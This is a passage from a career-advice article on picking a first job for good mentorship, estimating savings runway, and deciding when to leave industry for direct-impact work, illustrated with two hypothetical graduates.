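Two or three of these conversations are much better than one. People who left may be bitter, and recruiters probably choose contacts who are happy in the job. If two people who don't know each other both say that the manager cancelled most meetings, the applicant can be fairly confident that it's true.

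The applicant should also insist on meeting their future manager before accepting. They can ask what the last junior the manager supervised could do after a year that they couldn't do at the start. A good mentor will usually have a specific answer. If the company sets a test task, the applicant can ask the manager what was wrong with their work. The reply is a small sample of the feedback they would get in the job. Professional networking sites often show what the manager's previous staff went on to do.

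If managers find it harder to train beginners remotely, as the New York Fed economists believe, a new graduate should also ask how many days a week the manager and senior staff are in the office. A company can call itself office-based even if its most experienced people work from home.

Even careful applicants sometimes choose badly, so it makes sense to keep evaluating the job during the first few months. By the end of the first month, someone should have explained what good work looks like and corrected a piece of the new employee's work in detail. By the third or fourth month, the employee should have had a task whose result mattered to somebody, and be able to name a mistake they no longer make. Confusion and slow progress are normal at this stage, but it's a bad sign if nobody has looked at the employee's work.

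An employee who sees that sign should ask for a specific change, such as a weekly review or a different manager, and start looking elsewhere if nothing happens within a month or two. If only half of the jobs that look good to an applicant are good, someone who stays for two years whatever happens has a 50% chance of learning much, while someone who leaves a bad job after four months and tries once more has a 75% chance of finding a good one. But they can do this only if they can find another job or afford to spend time looking.

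### How much freedom do savings buy?

Runway is easy to estimate:

runway in months = (total saved − one-off costs) / monthly spending without a job

Suppose a graduate brings home $5,500 a month and spends $3,500, leaving $2,000 to save. Without a job, they would also pay $500 a month for health insurance, so they would need $4,000 a month. They set aside $4,000 for moving to a new city.

| Situation | Saved | Runway |
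|---|---|---|
| After one year | $24,000 | 5 months |
| After two years | $48,000 | 11 months |
| After two years, donating 10% of take-home pay | $34,800 | 7.7 months |
| After two years, spending $1,000 more a month | $24,000 | 4 months |

An extra $1,000 of spending cuts the runway by nearly two-thirds, because the graduate saves less and also needs more money for each month without work. A nicer flat therefore shortens the runway far more than a 10% donation does.

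Five months of savings is enough to leave a bad job and look for another in a good market, or to take a short fellowship that doesn't cover living expenses. It wouldn't have been enough for Irene Chang, who was still searching after almost a year. It is usually safer to look for the next job while still employed and keep the savings for emergencies or for an opportunity that requires leaving first.

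The same calculation helps with bonuses. Suppose the graduate gets an offer of direct work but would earn a $10,000 bonus by staying another five months. The bonus would pay for two and a half months without work, so the graduate would be giving up five months of direct work for half as much extra runway. Someone who already has eleven months of runway should take the offer, though someone with only one month might still wait for the bonus.

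### When should one leave?

Deciding to leave is easier if the person prepares for it before starting. They should apply for direct roles before accepting an industry job, and ask any employer that rejects them what was missing. Todd suggested that people interested in frontier companies ask the staff what to learn in a three-month crash course to be in the best position for a particular job. A future operations manager or policy researcher could ask other employers the same question about two years in industry.

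The answers help the employee name the skills to learn. "Leadership" is too vague, since almost any job will seem to provide some of it. "Run a project with three other people from plan to delivery" is specific enough for the employee to tell whether it has happened. Two or three such goals are enough. A job that offers no way of reaching them is the wrong one, even at an impressive company.

A review every six months, on dates fixed in advance, keeps an employee from staying in the job out of habit. At each review, they list what they have learned to do since the last one, ideally with a friend who will question flattering answers. If the list is short, they ask for harder work. If it is short again six months later, they should leave, even if they are comfortable and well liked. By then the company may value them more than ever because they are good at the work, even though they are no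 longer learning from it.

A promotion can get someone learning again, and it may be worth staying another year to manage people for the first time. Raymond and Dillon found that firms using Copilot hired about 13% fewer experienced software engineers from outside but filled as many of these posts internally as before. Someone with a proven record at one company may therefore find a senior job more easily there than elsewhere. But people who keep staying for promotions can end up staying for ten years. A promotion justifies a delay only if it teaches one of the named skills, or another that direct employers have asked for.

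A person who takes an industry job first should keep applying for direct work throughout, making one or two serious applications a year, whether or not they have made a formal pledge. If a good offer arrives before they planned to leave industry, they should normally take it, because the same employer may have no vacancy a year later. A good offer means useful work, a manager with time to correct it, and pay that covers the person's ordinary spending. If they are halfway through a project that would teach them a lot, they can ask to start two or three months later, which many employers will accept.

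### Two graduates

Ines, a hypothetical computer science graduate, has two offers. A 12-person AI safety team wants her as a research engineer, and a large software company would pay her twice as much. Two former members of the safety team tell her that its lead reads new engineers' code every week and gives them their own experiments within three months. She could do useful work there almost at once while having her mistakes corrected. To justify delaying that work, the software company would have to improve her skills much more than the safety team would, and nothing she has heard suggests that it could, so she joins the safety team.

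She would decide differently if the safety job were a three-month grant without a supervisor, or if the former staff had said the lead was always too busy to help. She still schedules a review for six months later, because a direct work job can also stop teaching her things.

Owen, also invented, studied economics and wants to work in operations. He applies for eight direct impact jobs and gets one interview, after which the employer points out that he has never been responsible for a budget or a supplier. He then gets offers from a large consulting firm and from a 40-person company that sells scheduling software to hospitals. The consulting firm can't say who would manage him. At the software company, he meets his future manager, who spends half an hour critiquing his test task and shows him a better approach. Two former employees say this is typical. He takes that job and writes down three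 goals: manage a budget, hire someone, and open a new hospital account from start to finish.

In Owen's fifth month, his manager leaves. The replacement rarely looks at Owen's work, so Owen asks to move to the team that handles new hospitals, and the company agrees. At his one-year review, he has met two of his goals. He applies for two direct impact jobs and is rejected from both, but one employer invites him to apply again. Four months later, he gets an offer to run operations at a small biosecurity nonprofit. He hasn't hired anyone yet, and his current company offers him a promotion that would let him hire.

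Owen takes the nonprofit job. He can learn hiring, the skill he lacks, in the new role, and his supervisor will be the director, who has run a larger organisation. He has saved $2,000 a month for 16 months, enough to cover the move and about seven months without work if the nonprofit runs out of money. If the nonprofit had wanted him only to book travel and manage an inbox, he would have done better to accept the promotion and apply again the following year.
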